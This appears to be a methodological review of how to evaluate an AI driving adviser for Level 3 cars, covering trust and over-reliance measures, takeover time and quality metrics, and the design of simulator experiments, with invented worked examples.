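Over-reliance is hard to measure with precision because only the wrong messages can reveal it. With 20 wrong messages, the 95% confidence intervals are about 39% to 78% for A and 8% to 42% for B. Measurement is harder still with a good adviser, because if only 2% of its messages were wrong, a driver would have to hear 1,000 to encounter 20 errors. Researchers can plant extra errors, but drivers will then learn that the adviser is unreliable and start checking it more. It is better to plant one or two errors per driver and pool the results from many drivers, although this reveals little about any individual.

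### Ratings and decisions can come apart

Ayoub and colleagues measured trust through ratings and decisions in a study of Level 3 driving. Their 42 participants, all students, watched videos over Zoom and did not drive. Each attended three sessions, in which the car handled 95%, 80% or 70% of the test scenes successfully.

Each session began with ten videos meant to shape the participant's trust. One group saw the car succeed every time, and the other saw it fail every time. Twenty test videos followed, with one, four or six failures depending on the session. Each test video paused for nine seconds before the car's response, and the participant said whether they would like to take over. After seeing what the car did, they could change their answer. Participants completed the situational trust scale once after the first ten videos and then after each test video.

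Ratings adjusted quickly to the car's accuracy in both groups. People's decisions still differed according to which ten videos they had seen first, so a developer who collected only ratings might have concluded that the effect of the early experience had worn off.

The study's "agreement fraction" is less convincing as a measure of trust. It is the share of scenes in which the participant's first answer matched the car's performance, that is, they declined to take over when it would succeed or asked to take over when it would fail. The group that had seen only successes scored higher. But in the 95% session, never asking to take over would score 95%, and always asking would score 5%. The higher score could therefore reflect complacency rather than better judgement of when the car would fail. Separate rates for successes and failures, as in the example of drivers A and B, would distinguish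 the two.

The "switch fraction", the share of scenes in which people changed their answer, was lower in the group that had seen only failures. A weakness of this measure is that someone who decides to take over after watching the car crash is using hindsight. The weather may also have helped people tell failures from successes, because the researchers added fog or snow to the failure scenes and bad weather to only three of the successful ones, although they warned participants that the car could fail in any weather. A participant who learned to distrust the car in fog would have shown good resolution in this experiment, but perhaps not on a real road.

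### When it makes sense to follow a doubtful suggestion

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, model a driver's decision to accept a car's suggestion as a bet. For each choice, they combine what the driver would gain or lose if the car is right with what they would gain or lose if it is wrong. With p as the car's accuracy:

value of a choice = p × (gain or loss if the car is right) + (1 − p) × (gain or loss if the car is wrong)

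The "optimal perceived gain" is the value of the best available choice, and the "actual achieved gain" is the value of the choice the driver makes. The gap between them measures how much worse the driver's choice is than the best one.

Suppose the car suggests braking for an obstacle and is right 80% of the time. The driver values braking at +8 if the obstacle is real and −2 if it is not, and carrying on at −9 if it is real and +2 if it is not. With these invented values, the expected value of braking is 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 2 = 6.0 and that of carrying on is −0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = −6.8, so carrying on is worse by 12.8.

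With these values, braking is the better choice if the car is right more than 19% of the time. The earlier calculation would count a driver who brakes for a false alarm as over-relying, even though braking was sensible given what they knew. That is a reason to report over-reliance separately for different kinds of message. Following a false "you can continue reading" could also be far worse than following wrong route advice, which wastes a few minutes.

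Zhang and colleagues asked 315 people in China to rate gains and losses on a 21-point scale for choosing a route, overtaking and avoiding a collision, in order to find realistic values. Respondents attached much larger gains and losses to choices that protected safety. The researchers then ran two experiments in the CARLA simulator with 54 participants each. When people had more than 3.5 seconds to decide, their choices approached the optimum. With less time, they tended to make simple, cautious choices whatever the car suggested.

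The last result complicates using compliance to measure trust. A driver who brakes two seconds after hearing "brake" might have braked anyway. Compliance is better evidence of trust when the advice comes with several seconds to spare, so this measure suits an adviser that speaks well before the takeover request.

The model has been fairly tested as a description of how people choose in these scenarios. The tests do not show that a smaller gap means fewer crashes, because the model's optimum is based on what people said they would gain or lose. Zhang and colleagues tried voice alerts that became more urgent as a driver's choices moved further from the optimum. The alerts improved decisions, but the study had only eight participants, and a follow-up that added visual cues had four.

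### Several systems behind one voice

The idea that good route advice could raise reliance on the driving system, which Feng offers as a hypothesis, has some indirect support.

*Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) found that trust can spread between components. When all the components shared one voice and one component became less reliable, trust ratings changed for all of them. With four voices, ratings fell only for the component that had become less reliable. The number of voices affected these ratings but not how people used the components.

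*Beyond the Halo*, by Torggler, Edwards and Wintersberger (2022), tested the idea in automated driving by giving the driving system and the infotainment system separate conversational agents. Participants supervised a Level 2 car while reading and talking to the agents. The researchers expected separate agents to help people match their trust to each system, but found no such effect in trust ratings, monitoring or driving behaviour. In a later journal article on the experiment, Wintersberger reports that participants already distinguished well between the systems and based their ratings mainly on the driving automation.

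Hardin (2026) reads this result more pessimistically in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, a position paper without an experiment. He takes the lack of a significant difference in trust as a sign that separate agents probably won't be enough, and argues that an agent should describe its abilities and limits more honestly. Wintersberger's account suggests another explanation, that there was little confusion for the second agent to remove. A nonsignificant difference is also weak evidence that the design has no effect.

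Neither reading settles the question for an advisory layer. Music and navigation are easy to tell apart from steering, but an adviser that talks about lanes, hazards and takeovers is much closer to the driving system, so drivers could more easily confuse the two.

More usefully, Hardin describes how little information such an agent may have about the car. In the simplest design, it only observes what the car does and comments on it, as a passenger would. A better-connected agent receives some explanations from the driving system, and a fully integrated one would be part of that system. If the simplest agent tells the driver "I slowed down because the left lane is closed", the reason is a guess, and "I" is misleading because the agent did not slow the car. Hardin proposes an experiment that tells only some participants how the agent connects to the driving system, then measures how trust and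 perceived risk change.

*Embodied Conversational Agent Teams for Trust Calibration in Automated Vehicles* (Premstaller, Kotsios and Wintersberger, 2023) used comic strips to compare single agents with teams of agents modelled on a company hierarchy and a spaceship crew. The results gave the team approach some tentative support, but people's opinions about comic strips are weak evidence of how they would behave in a moving car.

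A direct test would vary the quality of the advice and the driving independently, as Feng recommends, while keeping the presentation the same. Imagine these results, which are invented, for the share of drivers who leave the car in control at the roadworks:

| | Poor advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Poor driving | 40% | 60% |
| Good driving | 70% | 80% |

Good advice raises delegation by 20 percentage points in the car that drives badly, even though its driving has not improved. An overall trust score would also rise, and evaluators could easily mistake that for a success. Feng also warns that a friendly conversation after a driving failure might restore the driver's confidence before anyone has fixed the fault. Testers should therefore check what drivers delegate afterwards as well as how they feel about the apology.

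### Estimating trust during the drive

If a car could tell how much a driver trusted it, it could give an overtrusting driver an earlier warning. Jeevanandam and Jain's method, from August 2026, estimates trust, perceived risk and workload once a second on a scale from 0 to 1. It keeps a range of possible values for each and narrows the range as evidence comes in. The underlying model is simple:

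next state = A × current state + B × roadworks + C + error

The roadworks variable is 1 inside a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The method fits A, B and C to each driver from the first part of the drive, and finds the smallest error limits consistent with the driver's own ratings. It then looks for thresholds at which that driver tends to use the automation. One participant was more likely to use it when perceived risk was below 0.3 and trust was above 0.65. If this participant switches the automation on, the method can discard states that do not fit that choice. The driver's occasional ratings further narrow the range of possible states.

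Jeevanandam and Jain tried this with 20 people aged 19 to 33 in a driving simulator, on a route where construction zones forced the car into the opposite lane. They excluded three people who never switched the automation on or off during the first part, and two who crashed. They say they analysed the remaining 15, but their results table includes only 14.

For 11 of these 14, at least 75% of the later ratings were consistent with the estimated range. Consistency means less when the range is wide, because more ratings would fit it. Two participants had perfect consistency, but their ranges covered, on average, 0.4% and 38% of all possible states, so only the first estimate is very informative. The percentages also suggest that each person gave only a few ratings in the test period.

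The method was better than the two alternatives at forecasting whether the driver would be using the automation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.74 for forecasts 15 seconds ahead and 0.82 for 60 seconds ahead. A particle filter, which is a standard probabilistic method, scored 0.72 and 0.76, and the model without updates scored 0.67 and 0.68. Results varied a lot between drivers. Each update took less than a tenth of a second on a desktop computer, so speed is not an obstacle.

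The larger problem is that the automation never made a mistake, so drivers could not trust it too much. The experiment therefore could not test whether the method detects overtrust, which is the main reason to want it in a car. The researchers also checked the trust estimates against the driver's own ratings from the same drive, which have all the weaknesses of a single rating. The forecasts of automation use are better validated, since a tester can see whether the automation is on. Before an adviser changes its warnings based on either, somebody would need to repeat the experiment with automation that sometimes fails and check that the estimates identify the drivers who keep relying on it when they shouldn't.

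## Driving and eye-tracking records as evidence of takeover quality

Drivers could trust an adviser exactly as much as it deserves and still take over badly. To assess takeovers, testers record where drivers look, how they use the wheel and pedals, and where the car goes. Deciding what counts as a good takeover is harder than collecting these data, which is fairly easy because eye-tracking glasses can take 200 readings a second.

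### From the film to the open lane

Suppose the car is in the left lane, which is closed ahead, and the takeover request sounds while the driver is watching the film. Testers can time six moments, but each leaves some question about the takeover unanswered.

| Moment | How testers detect it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes leave the film | First rapid eye movement away from the screen | Where the driver looks next |
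| Eyes reach the road | First steady gaze at the road | Whether the driver has understood the cones |
| Hands reach the wheel | Touch sensor or video | Whether the driver knows which way to steer |
| First input | For example, 2° of steering or 10% of brake travel | Whether the input was deliberate, or correct |
| Manoeuvre | The car's centre crosses the lane line | Whether there was a safe gap in the next lane |
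| Stable driving | Speed and lane position stay within set limits | Whether the driver could cope with another hazard |

Takeover time usually means the time from the request to the driver's first input, but researchers disagree about what counts as an input. *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues) reviewed 71 papers and listed ten different thresholds. The steering thresholds ranged from 0.25° to 10°, and the braking thresholds from 0.036% to 10% of pedal travel. If a driver turns the wheel steadily at 10° a second, the lowest and highest steering thresholds give takeover times almost a second apart. Thirty of the papers measured the time until the driver switched the automation off, which in some cars requires only a button press.

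Even with an agreed threshold, the first input is an incomplete sign of readiness, because a startled driver can jerk the wheel before understanding the situation. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite two studies in which the time people needed to get into position to drive hardly changed between scenarios, and suggest that this part of the response is largely reflex. If so, it is weak evidence that the driver has understood the roadworks.

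If an AI adviser mentions roadworks 20 seconds before the takeover request, the driver may already be holding the wheel when timing starts, and some drivers will take over before the request comes. Testers should therefore time each response from the first piece of advice as well as from the request. They should also keep early takeovers in the analysis, since these may be the adviser's main effect.

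### Measures of the driving

The usual measures of takeover quality come from the car's position, speed and controls.

| Measure | Calculation | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | Smallest value of gap ÷ closing speed, from the request to the end of the manoeuvre | s |
| Peak longitudinal acceleration | Largest change in speed per second, with braking reported separately | m/s² |
| Peak lateral acceleration | Largest value of speed × yaw rate (how fast the car is turning, in radians per second) | m/s² |
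| Lane-position variability | √(Σ(y − ȳ)² ÷ (n − 1)), where y is each of n readings of the distance from the lane centre and ȳ is their average | m |
| Steering corrections | Times the wheel turns by a set angle one way and then at least as far back, ÷ minutes of driving | per minute |
| Stabilisation time | Time from the request until speed and lane position stay within set limits for, say, five seconds | s |
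| Collisions | Takeovers with a collision ÷ all takeovers | % |

Most of these measures depend on choices that a report has to state. Time to collision assumes both vehicles keep their present speed, and it is undefined when the gap is not closing. Lane-position variability should exclude the lane change, because moving 3.5 metres sideways would mask any weaving afterwards. The report also has to state the minimum angle that counts as a steering correction and the limits used to define stabilisation time.

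Collisions need the least interpretation, but they are too rare to measure precisely in a typical experiment. If nobody crashes in 100 independent takeovers, the true rate could still be about 3%.

Two invented takeovers show why a fast response can be a poor one. Mia and Tom are both travelling at 100 km/h when they get the takeover request, ten seconds before reaching a barrier that closes the left lane, and neither brakes.

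| | Mia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road | 0.6 s | 0.9 s |
| First input | 1.4 s | 3.5 s |
| Clear of the closed lane | 8.9 s | 7.0 s |
| Minimum time to collision | 1.1 s | 3.0 s |
| Distance left to the barrier | 31 m | 83 m |
| Peak lateral acceleration | 5.5 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |
| Stabilisation time | 14 s | 9 s |

Mia grabs the wheel at once, then takes more than five seconds to work out which lane is closed before she swerves. Tom looks at the road and his right-hand mirror first, then changes lanes smoothly. Mia would score more than twice as well as Tom in a study that reported only takeover time, and the same as him in one that counted only collisions.

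Minimum time to collision can also mislead. Suppose a third driver, Ines, brakes as hard as she can two seconds after the request and stops in the motorway lane. She is still 222 metres from the barrier when she starts braking, so her minimum time to collision is 8.0 seconds, by far the best of the three. But the lorry behind her may be much closer than the barrier. Liang and colleagues make a similar point in their review, citing earlier work in which drivers often achieved a long minimum time to collision by braking abruptly. Testers should also calculate minimum time to collision for the vehicles behind and in the next lane.

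### Experts, drivers and questions about the scene

A trained observer can notice mistakes that a single measure misses, such as changing lanes without checking the mirror. In 2018 Frederik Naujoks and colleagues published the Takeover Controllability Rating, in which trained raters watch a video of each takeover and score it from 1 to 10. A 1 means a perfect takeover, 2 or 3 means imprecise driving, 4 to 6 means driving errors, 7 to 9 means the driver endangered someone, and 10 means the driver lost control of the situation. Mia would probably get a 7 or 8 and Tom a 1 or 2.

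The rating depends on human judgement, so at least two people should score each video independently, and the report should include how well they agreed. In a test of an adviser, the raters should also watch without sound. Otherwise they will hear which drivers had the adviser and may score those drivers more generously.

Drivers can also report how ready they felt, ideally immediately after the takeover and before anyone tells them how well they did. Even then, a near miss will have influenced the answer. These reports are most useful alongside the driving data, because comparing the two identifies drivers who felt ready but drove badly. An adviser that simply accepted a driver's claim to be ready would fail these drivers.

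Testers need to measure separately whether drivers understood the scene, and self-ratings are a poor way to do it. In a well-known method developed by Mica Endsley, the tester freezes the simulator without warning, blanks the screens and asks the driver questions, such as which lane was closed, whether a vehicle was alongside and what the car was about to do. Freezing ruins the rest of the takeover, so testers should do it on separate runs.

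The results also need a correction for guessing. With two lanes, about half of the drivers who don't know the right one will guess it. If 80% answer correctly, the share who knew is closer to (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 60%. Testers should also ask about things the adviser did not mention, because a driver who has just heard "left lane closed" can repeat it without having looked.

### What 129 studies found about speed

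Most research on takeovers has measured their speed. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 mean takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The meta-analysis compared conditions within the same study, which gives a fairer estimate of each effect than comparing different studies.

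| Condition | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Visual task without holding a device | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Request with sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s (five studies at most) |
| Driver could anticipate the request | −0.54 s (five studies at most) |

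Age had no consistent effect. For the roadworks example, the figures suggest that watching a film on a handheld phone delays the driver's response more than watching one on the car's screen.

A short takeover time is a doubtful goal, as the first row shows. Drivers who are given more time take longer to respond, and the longest mean takeover time, almost 20 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Those drivers could presumably have responded sooner but had no reason to. An adviser that warns drivers early might lengthen takeover times while improving the takeovers.

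Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and these drivers are the most likely to run out of time. Suppose that takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and follow a log-normal distribution, which is common for response times and has a long tail of slow ones. One driver in twenty would then need more than 5.8 seconds, and one in a hundred more than 8. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, give a similar warning about the meta-analysis and add that it covered takeover time but not takeover quality.

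Two other features of the meta-analysis limit its use for evaluating advisers. Only five of the studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues also left out studies in which the hazard and the takeover request appeared at different moments, because they could not tell which one drivers had responded to. That was sensible for their purpose, but a driver with an adviser will often hear about a hazard such as roadworks, see it and receive the request at three different times.

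### How much time to give

The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues covers 100 articles and asks how long the time budget should be. They split it into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre after the driver consciously starts controlling the car. In the tabulated experiments, the recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. The calculated averages were 2.65 seconds for takeover time and 6.00 seconds for the buffer, so most of the budget comes after the driver takes control, which is the moment takeover studies usually measure.

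The six-second average is less reliable than it looks and partly reflects which time budgets researchers chose to test. Eight of the eleven studies in the table recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one, and several had tested nothing above eight seconds. The studies also used different criteria. One recommended 10 seconds as both safe and efficient, while another, not in the table, found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

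Liang and colleagues propose that takeover outcomes follow an upside-down U as the time budget grows. Outcomes improve while drivers gain time they need, then slowly decline as drivers become impatient or treat an early request as a false alarm. The team has not yet fitted this hypothesized curve to data, but expects safety to stay high past the peak, with the decline mainly in comfort and efficiency. An adviser might avoid some of that decline by telling the driver about the roadworks early while the car keeps control, though this would need its own experiment.

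### Nine takeovers each

In an experiment at Delft University of Technology, Liang, Kästle and colleagues collected several kinds of measure from the same takeovers (*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, 2025). Each of 57 people took over nine times in a driving simulator, once for each combination of three traffic densities (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) and three difficulty levels of a memory task, in which they tracked the position of a blue box. After 30 to 60 seconds of automated driving at 100 km/h, three beeps and a text message announced the takeover, and the driver had to steer round a crash that blocked the lane seven seconds ahead.

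The researchers analysed 466 of the 513 takeovers. Of the 47 they excluded, 31 had incomplete questionnaires or equipment faults. In the other 16, the driver took control before the request or forgot to press the button that switched to manual driving.

They used ten measures: three reaction times, three ratings by the driver and four measures of the driving. They trained a machine-learning model, XGBoost, to estimate each one from the driver's traits, such as age, experience and driving style. They then added either situational awareness (how well the driver grasped the scene) or spare capacity (the driver's ability minus the demands of the task), both derived from self-ratings and eye tracking. The table gives the average error for five of the ten measures.

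| Measure | Traits only | Traits and awareness | Traits and spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to press the button | 0.50 s | 0.45 s | 0.48 s |
| Takeover time | 1.01 s | 0.95 s | 0.90 s |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Minimum time to collision | 0.82 s | 0.82 s | 0.80 s |
| Peak braking | 2.95 m/s² | 2.87 m/s² | 2.49 m/s² |

Awareness helped most with quick reactions, such as pressing the button and looking at the road. Spare capacity helped more with takeover time, satisfaction, and how hard people braked and steered. Neither significantly improved the estimates of minimum time to collision. This is decent evidence that a takeover has several partly separate qualities, and that an adviser could improve one without affecting another.

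It is weaker evidence about causes. People rated their awareness and capacity after each takeover, so someone who had just braked hard may have called the task difficult for that reason. The eye-tracking data also ran until the end of the lane change. The models therefore explain takeovers afterwards, which is easier than predicting their quality in advance, as a driver model must. Even with spare capacity included, the error for peak braking was 2.5 m/s², about a quarter of the hardest braking most cars can manage on a dry road.

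The satisfaction ratings are another reason to be cautious about self-assessment. The drivers who were most satisfied with their takeovers tended to rate their own ability highly, accept risk and spend less time looking in the side mirrors. Brief checks may have been enough in an easy scene, but confident drivers may also have looked less carefully.

### Time budgets that adapt to the driver

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) uses an experiment with the same design and number of drivers to work out how much time a car should give drivers to take over. After each takeover, drivers said how many seconds they would have liked added to, or taken from, the seven they had. Those who needed longer to take over generally wanted a longer budget. Across groups of drivers with similar takeover times, the preferred budget was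 close to 0.86 × the group's median takeover time + 6.14 seconds. A group with a median of three seconds would therefore want about 8.7 seconds.

The rule they propose has two steps:

- If the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, time budget = predicted takeover time + 6.35 s
- If it is longer than 3 seconds, time budget = predicted takeover time + 5.30 s

Because of the jump between the two steps, drivers whom the car expects to need from just over 3.0 to about 4.0 seconds get less time than a driver expected to need 3.0. For example, a driver expected to need 3.1 seconds gets 8.40 seconds, while one expected to need 3.0 gets 9.35. A carmaker could avoid this by using the straight-line formula, which rises smoothly.

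If a car already gives drivers ten seconds to take over, the rule would give more time only to drivers expected to need more than 4.7 seconds. That might still be worthwhile, because these drivers are most at risk.

The evidence for the rule is preliminary. The rule matched the time budgets drivers said they wanted better than a fixed seven seconds did, with an average error 13% smaller. But the researchers derived the rule from those same preferences, and no driver experienced an adaptive budget. Nobody crashed, so the experiment cannot show how much time people need to avoid a collision.

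Liang and colleagues also found that takeovers with buffers of five to six seconds had the best results, including gentler braking and a longer minimum time to collision. However, every driver had seven seconds, so the buffer was seven minus the takeover time, and these drivers had taken over within one or two seconds. The result shows that quick drivers did better in this scene, but not that more time would have helped the slow ones. An experiment that gave different drivers different time budgets could separate the effect of taking over quickly from the effect of having more time. The result also means that Mia is not typical. Speed and quality often go together when the lane is blocked seven seconds ahead, but a tester still has to measure both.

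### One score for a takeover

In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues recommend using a single score, partly because plotting an upside-down U requires one measure for the vertical axis. They suggest combining driving measures with ratings of workload and comfort, and choosing the weights according to the design goals or participants' preferences. Participants could compare the measures two at a time and say which matters more, as they do in NASA's workload questionnaire. Measures chosen more often would get larger weights.

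Either method makes the score depend on someone's priorities. For example, we can convert three measures for Mia, Tom and Ines to a scale from 0 to 1. Speed is 1 − takeover time ÷ 5, safety is minimum time to collision ÷ 4, capped at 1, and smoothness is 1 − peak acceleration or braking ÷ 8. Ines's first input came at 2.0 seconds, and her peak braking was 8 m/s².

| Weights (speed, safety, smoothness) | Mia | Tom | Ines |
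|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.44 | **0.61** | 0.53 |
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | **0.59** | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.67 | **0.72** |

Each driver ranks first in one row, although their driving is the same in every row. The last row is the most worrying, because putting more weight on "safety" rewards the driver who stopped in a motorway lane. The safety measure ignores the traffic behind, and no choice of weights would correct that.

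A weighted average also lets a good result on one measure offset a dangerous result on another. A driver who misses the barrier by a metre can regain some of the lost points by reacting quickly. It is safer to first fail any takeover with a collision, or with a minimum time to collision below a set limit, and then use the composite score to compare only the takeovers that pass. The report should give the share of failures separately, since an adviser could raise both the average score and the number of failures.

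Developers should fix the limit before they see the data, because a small change can reverse the result. Suppose 200 takeovers with an adviser and 200 without produce these invented numbers of failures:

| Limit for minimum time to collision | With adviser | Without adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 s | 11 | 8 |
| 2.0 s | 20 | 20 |

A developer who chose the limit afterwards could truthfully report that the adviser had halved the number of dangerous takeovers. The developer could also choose the measure afterwards. In the Delft data, the memory task significantly shortened the minimum time to collision but had no significant effect on peak braking or steering, so a researcher could make the task look harmful or harmless by choosing which result to report. The plan should therefore also name the main measure, the vehicles and period it covers, and the reasons for excluding a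 takeover.

A limit can also apply to drivers as a group. In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Li and others that compared buffers of three, four, five and six seconds. They report that four seconds was the shortest buffer that kept the collision rate within a limit set in advance. Their 2025 paper on adaptive budgets instead says that drivers completed every takeover and liked the four-second buffer best. Anyone using the four-second figure should check the original study first, because a buffer that drivers like may not keep collisions below a limit.

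## Simulator experiments

Measures of trust and takeover quality describe how people drove with an adviser, but to tell whether it helped, testers also need to know how those people would have driven without it. Simulators suit this comparison because every driver can face the same roadworks and nobody gets hurt when the adviser is wrong. The main difficulty is making the comparison fair. Drivers might do better with an adviser because it told them which lane was closed, or because any voice would have woken them up.

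### Four versions of the same drive

Suppose each driver watches a film for 15 minutes while a simulated Level 3 car drives along a motorway towards a barrier that closes the left lane. Every driver gets the same takeover request ten seconds before the car would reach the barrier. A computer randomly assigns each driver to one of four conditions, which differ only in what happens during the minute before the request.

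| Condition | What the driver hears before the request | Failed takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | 20% |
| Generic talk | A chat about the film, as long as the adaptive adviser's conversation | 18% |
| Fixed warning | "Roadworks ahead, left lane closed", at the same moment for everyone | 12% |
| Adaptive adviser | Advice that depends on the road and on what the driver does and says | 10% |

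The failure rates are invented. A takeover fails if the driver hits something, comes closer to a collision than a preset limit allows, or does not respond.

Comparing generic talk with silence shows the effect of conversation alone, which could keep drivers alert or distract them. Comparing the fixed warning with silence shows how much a plain early notice helps. Comparing the adaptive adviser with generic talk shows how much relevant advice helps when the amount of talking is the same, and comparing it with the fixed warning shows whether the adaptation is worthwhile. In this example, a developer who tested only silence and the adaptive adviser would attribute a fall of ten percentage points to the AI, although the fixed warning, a single recorded sentence, achieves eight of them.

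The adaptive adviser might speak to one driver for five seconds and to another for twenty. To keep the talk equal in length across groups, the tester can pair each driver in the generic-talk group with one in the adaptive group and copy the timing of that conversation. A fifth group could hear the advice that the adviser gave to somebody else. If these drivers did just as well as the adaptive group, the advice would be useful without being tailored to the driver.

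It also helps to compare the conversation with tasks of known difficulty. Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, did this on real roads with 32 drivers. They compared talking to Google's Gemini Live with hands-free phone calls, turn-by-turn directions (an easy task) and a memory test called Operation Span (a hard one). A simulator study could use the same easy and hard tasks to show how distracting a conversation is, rather than only whether it is more distracting than silence.

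### Wrong advice and drivers who never respond

Some trials have to contain wrong advice. If the adviser is always right, drivers who obey it without looking will get the best results, and the adviser that makes people most obedient will score highest. The tester could give everyone correct advice at the first roadworks, so that wrong advice doesn't affect the main comparison, and then have the adviser name the wrong lane at a randomly chosen later set of roadworks. Participants should be told beforehand that the adviser can make mistakes, as buyers of the car would be.

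These trials also show how accurate the adviser has to be. Suppose 10% of takeovers fail after correct advice, 50% after wrong advice and 20% in silence. If e is the share of advice that is wrong, then:

failure rate with the adviser = 0.10 × (1 − e) + 0.50 × e

This equals 20% when e is 0.25, so the adviser would do more harm than good if more than a quarter of its advice were wrong. At an error rate of 5%, 12% of takeovers would fail, and the adviser would no longer do better than the fixed warning in the table, assuming the fixed warning was always right.

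Drivers who never respond to the takeover request must stay in the analysis. For example, 15 of 100 drivers might fail to respond without the adviser, while the others take 3.0 seconds on average. With the adviser, only 4 of 100 might fail to respond, while the others take 3.3 seconds. The adviser may have roused eleven drivers who would otherwise have done nothing, and they probably respond more slowly than the rest, which raises the average. If the tester drops the drivers who didn't respond, the adviser therefore seems to slow people down. A driver who does not respond counts as a failed takeover, and their takeover time should be recorded as "more than ten seconds". Survival analysis, a set of methods first used for the time until death or relapse, can handle such incomplete times.

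For the same reason, drivers are counted in the group the computer assigned them to, even if they ignored the adviser or asked it to be quiet. An adviser is less useful if people switch it off, and excluding those people from the analysis would hide that.

### A question changes what it measures

An adaptive adviser complicates the experiment because it also measures the driver's behaviour, by asking questions. Feng argues that these questions change the behaviour they are meant to measure. For example, asking "Which lane is open?" makes the driver search for the open lane. A correct answer therefore does not show that the driver would have known without being asked, and the search may have taken time they needed to check the mirror.

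This can be a good thing, since a question that makes the driver ready has done its job. It is a problem for software that estimates readiness from glances, as these invented figures show:

| | Silence | Adviser says "please look ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who look at the road | 30 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Those who look and know which lane is open | 24 | 45 |
| Share of glances that indicate knowledge | 80% | 50% |

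The prompt helps because it increases the number of drivers who look and know which lane is open. But software trained on the drives without the prompt would still treat a glance as a fairly reliable sign of readiness. If it passed everyone who looked, it would wrongly pass 6 drivers without the prompt and 45 with it.

A question from the adviser can both change a driver's understanding of the scene and reveal it. To separate these effects, a tester can have the adviser question a randomly chosen half of the drivers, then freeze the simulator and test every driver's understanding. The difference in test results between the two halves measures how much the question changed drivers' understanding. Comparing the questioned drivers' answers with their test results shows how much the question revealed.

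One consequence is that testers should log the interaction policy along with its decisions, including every decision to stay silent. Feng warns that prompts can appear to help when the adviser simply issued them in easier situations. Suppose that prompting has no effect at all, but the adviser prompts mostly in easy scenes:

| | Prompted | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy scenes | 4 failures in 80 (5%) | 1 failure in 20 (5%) |
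| Hard scenes | 6 failures in 20 (30%) | 24 failures in 80 (30%) |
| All scenes | 10 failures in 100 (10%) | 25 failures in 100 (25%) |

Anyone who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that prompting prevents more than half of all failures. Random assignment prevents this mistake in comparisons between the four conditions, but not in comparisons within the adaptive condition, where the adviser chooses when to speak. The log therefore needs to record what information the adviser had at each moment, which actions it could have taken and which one it took. When speaking and staying silent are both acceptable, the adviser can also choose between them at random and record the probability of each choice, which lets the tester estimate the effect of speaking.

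Researchers usually fit a model that predicts readiness to some drivers and test it on others. This shows whether the model works for new people, but not whether it works for new kinds of prompts, because both groups have heard the same kind. Feng recommends holding out interaction policies as well. With the four conditions above, a tester could fit the model to the silence, generic-talk and fixed-warning groups and test it on the adaptive group, then repeat this with each of the other conditions held out. The tester should report how many unready drivers the model classified as ready, because average accuracy can look acceptable while this number grows.

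A model that fails such a test may still be worth keeping. According to Feng, adjusting its thresholds is sometimes enough, and in other cases refitting it with the same inputs may solve the problem. The conversation history is worth adding as an input only if it explains differences in drivers' responses that the existing inputs miss. This order seems sensible because the next update to the adviser can change any input that is added.

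### Talk, or the information in it?

None of the published experiments has all four conditions, and this affects what each one can show. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2026), in its review of earlier work, repeats the common claim that a voice agent made drivers 39% more likely to take over successfully. The original study, *Exploring the benefits of conversing with a digital voice assistant* (Mahajan, Large and colleagues), found something different.

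Twenty-four people each took two half-hour drives in a simulator at the University of Nottingham, one with a voice assistant and one without, in varying order. The car drove itself for about 25 minutes. An experimenter played recorded messages at least every three minutes, on topics such as the driver's calendar, music, speed limits and upcoming services. The assistant started no new conversation in the minute before the takeover request.

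The 39% comes from a statistical model of takeover time, which Mahajan and colleagues defined as the time until the driver had their hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals and eyes on the road. In the model, the voice assistant multiplied takeover time by an estimated 0.61, so a five-second takeover would take about three seconds. The abstract describes this as a 39% higher likelihood of a "timely takeover", which may be where the confusion started. The study could hardly have found an increase in successful takeovers, because all the drivers seem to have succeeded, and Mahajan and colleagues mention that the drivers went on to stop at a red light.

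The estimate is also imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 59% shorter. The model also adjusts for where drivers looked during a minute that included the takeover, although the assistant influenced where they looked. The 39% is therefore a difference between drivers with similar glances, and the assistant's total effect could be larger or smaller.

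The same study provides better evidence on alertness. After the drive, drivers rated from memory how sleepy they had been just before the takeover, averaging 5.5 out of 9 with the assistant and 6.8 without it. Six drivers briefly nodded off without the assistant, and none did with it. But the assistant had also told them about a pedestrian crossing and a new speed limit ahead. Because the experiment had no condition in which the assistant made only generic conversation, it cannot separate the benefit of staying awake from that of knowing what was coming.

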